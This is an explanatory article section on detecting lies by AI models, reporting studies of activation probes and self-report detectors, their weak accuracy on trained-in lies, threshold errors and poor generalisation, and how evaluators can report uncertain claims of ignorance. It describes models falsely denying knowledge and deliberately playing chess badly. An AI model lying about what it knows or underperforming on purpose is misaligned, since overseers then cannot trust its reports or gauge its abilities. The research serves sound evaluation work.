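| Detector | What it uses | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model gives its answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
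| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

To find out why the scores fell, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender secret as an instruction to models that hadn't been trained on it. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 85%, so training the secret into the model probably weakened the probe. The other two detectors did badly even on the instructed version, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie at all. In a comparison of 31 models, detectors did better on the more capable ones, but the comparison covered only instructed lies.

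A detector that scores 65% is not accurate enough to count false claims of ignorance. In the example of 100 questions, it might flag 9 of the 15 false claims and 6 of the 20 true ones. Its total of 15 would happen to be right, but 6 of the claims it flagged would be true, and it would miss 6 false ones.

It is also difficult to set the threshold at which a probe flags an answer as a lie. The Apollo probe's developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

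Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they still think is plausible, is that detectors will be one useful tool among several. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance it believes it has a certain goal. They conclude that current methods fall far short of the strong hope. A claim that a censored model sincerely believes it knows nothing about 1989 would need the same kind of confidence.

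Training detectors on more lies has not made them reliable on new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues, in research for Anthropic's fellowship programme and the training programme MATS, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The models contradicted facts they had stated, denied abilities they had, or agreed with users against their own earlier answers. The researchers used half the kinds of lie to train Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model without this training.

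Detectors that worked on a new kind of lie seemed to do so because it resembled the lies they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, perhaps because both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. A detector trained on false statements about the world may therefore miss false claims of ignorance, which are statements about the model itself.

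About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with fuller information, and Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels. Their result is also specific to one kind of fine-tuning on fairly small models. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any training when they simply asked it whether there had been a lie. Models of all sizes did better when asked about another AI's conduct than about their own.

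### What to report when nobody can establish what the model knows

If elicitation and detectors leave some claims of ignorance unresolved, an evaluator should report a range. In the version of the example where elicitation missed 10 facts, the tester has established 15 false accounts and 5 false claims of ignorance, so at least 20% of the 100 replies misrepresent what the model knows. If the other 30 claims of ignorance, which remain unresolved, were all false, the rate would be 50%. The true rate is 30%, which falls within this range, but the tester cannot determine it. MASK's usual scoring would count none of the 30 unresolved claims as lies, and so would report only the lowest possible rate.

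The evaluator can sometimes narrow the range by trying more elicitation methods. The evaluator should report how well each method recovers facts that the model certainly has, such as facts planted by training. If a method recovers only half of these, its failure to find a fact about 1989 is weak evidence that the fact is absent. The evaluator can also ask about invented events to check whether a method is only eliciting guesses.

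Some findings don't depend on what the model believes. For example, an evaluator can report that a model describes the shooting when it translates a memoir but denies it when a user asks, without deciding whether the denial is a lie, a habit or a changed belief. The contradiction is a fault in the product in all three cases. Smith and colleagues suggest that purely behavioural tests like this may be more practical for now, although the tests can't identify deception.

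For unresolved claims of ignorance, "using these methods, we found no sign that the model knows this" is more accurate than "the model does not know" or "the model was honest". Publishing the questions and the number of replies of each kind also lets readers calculate their own rate if they would count refusals or claims of ignorance differently.
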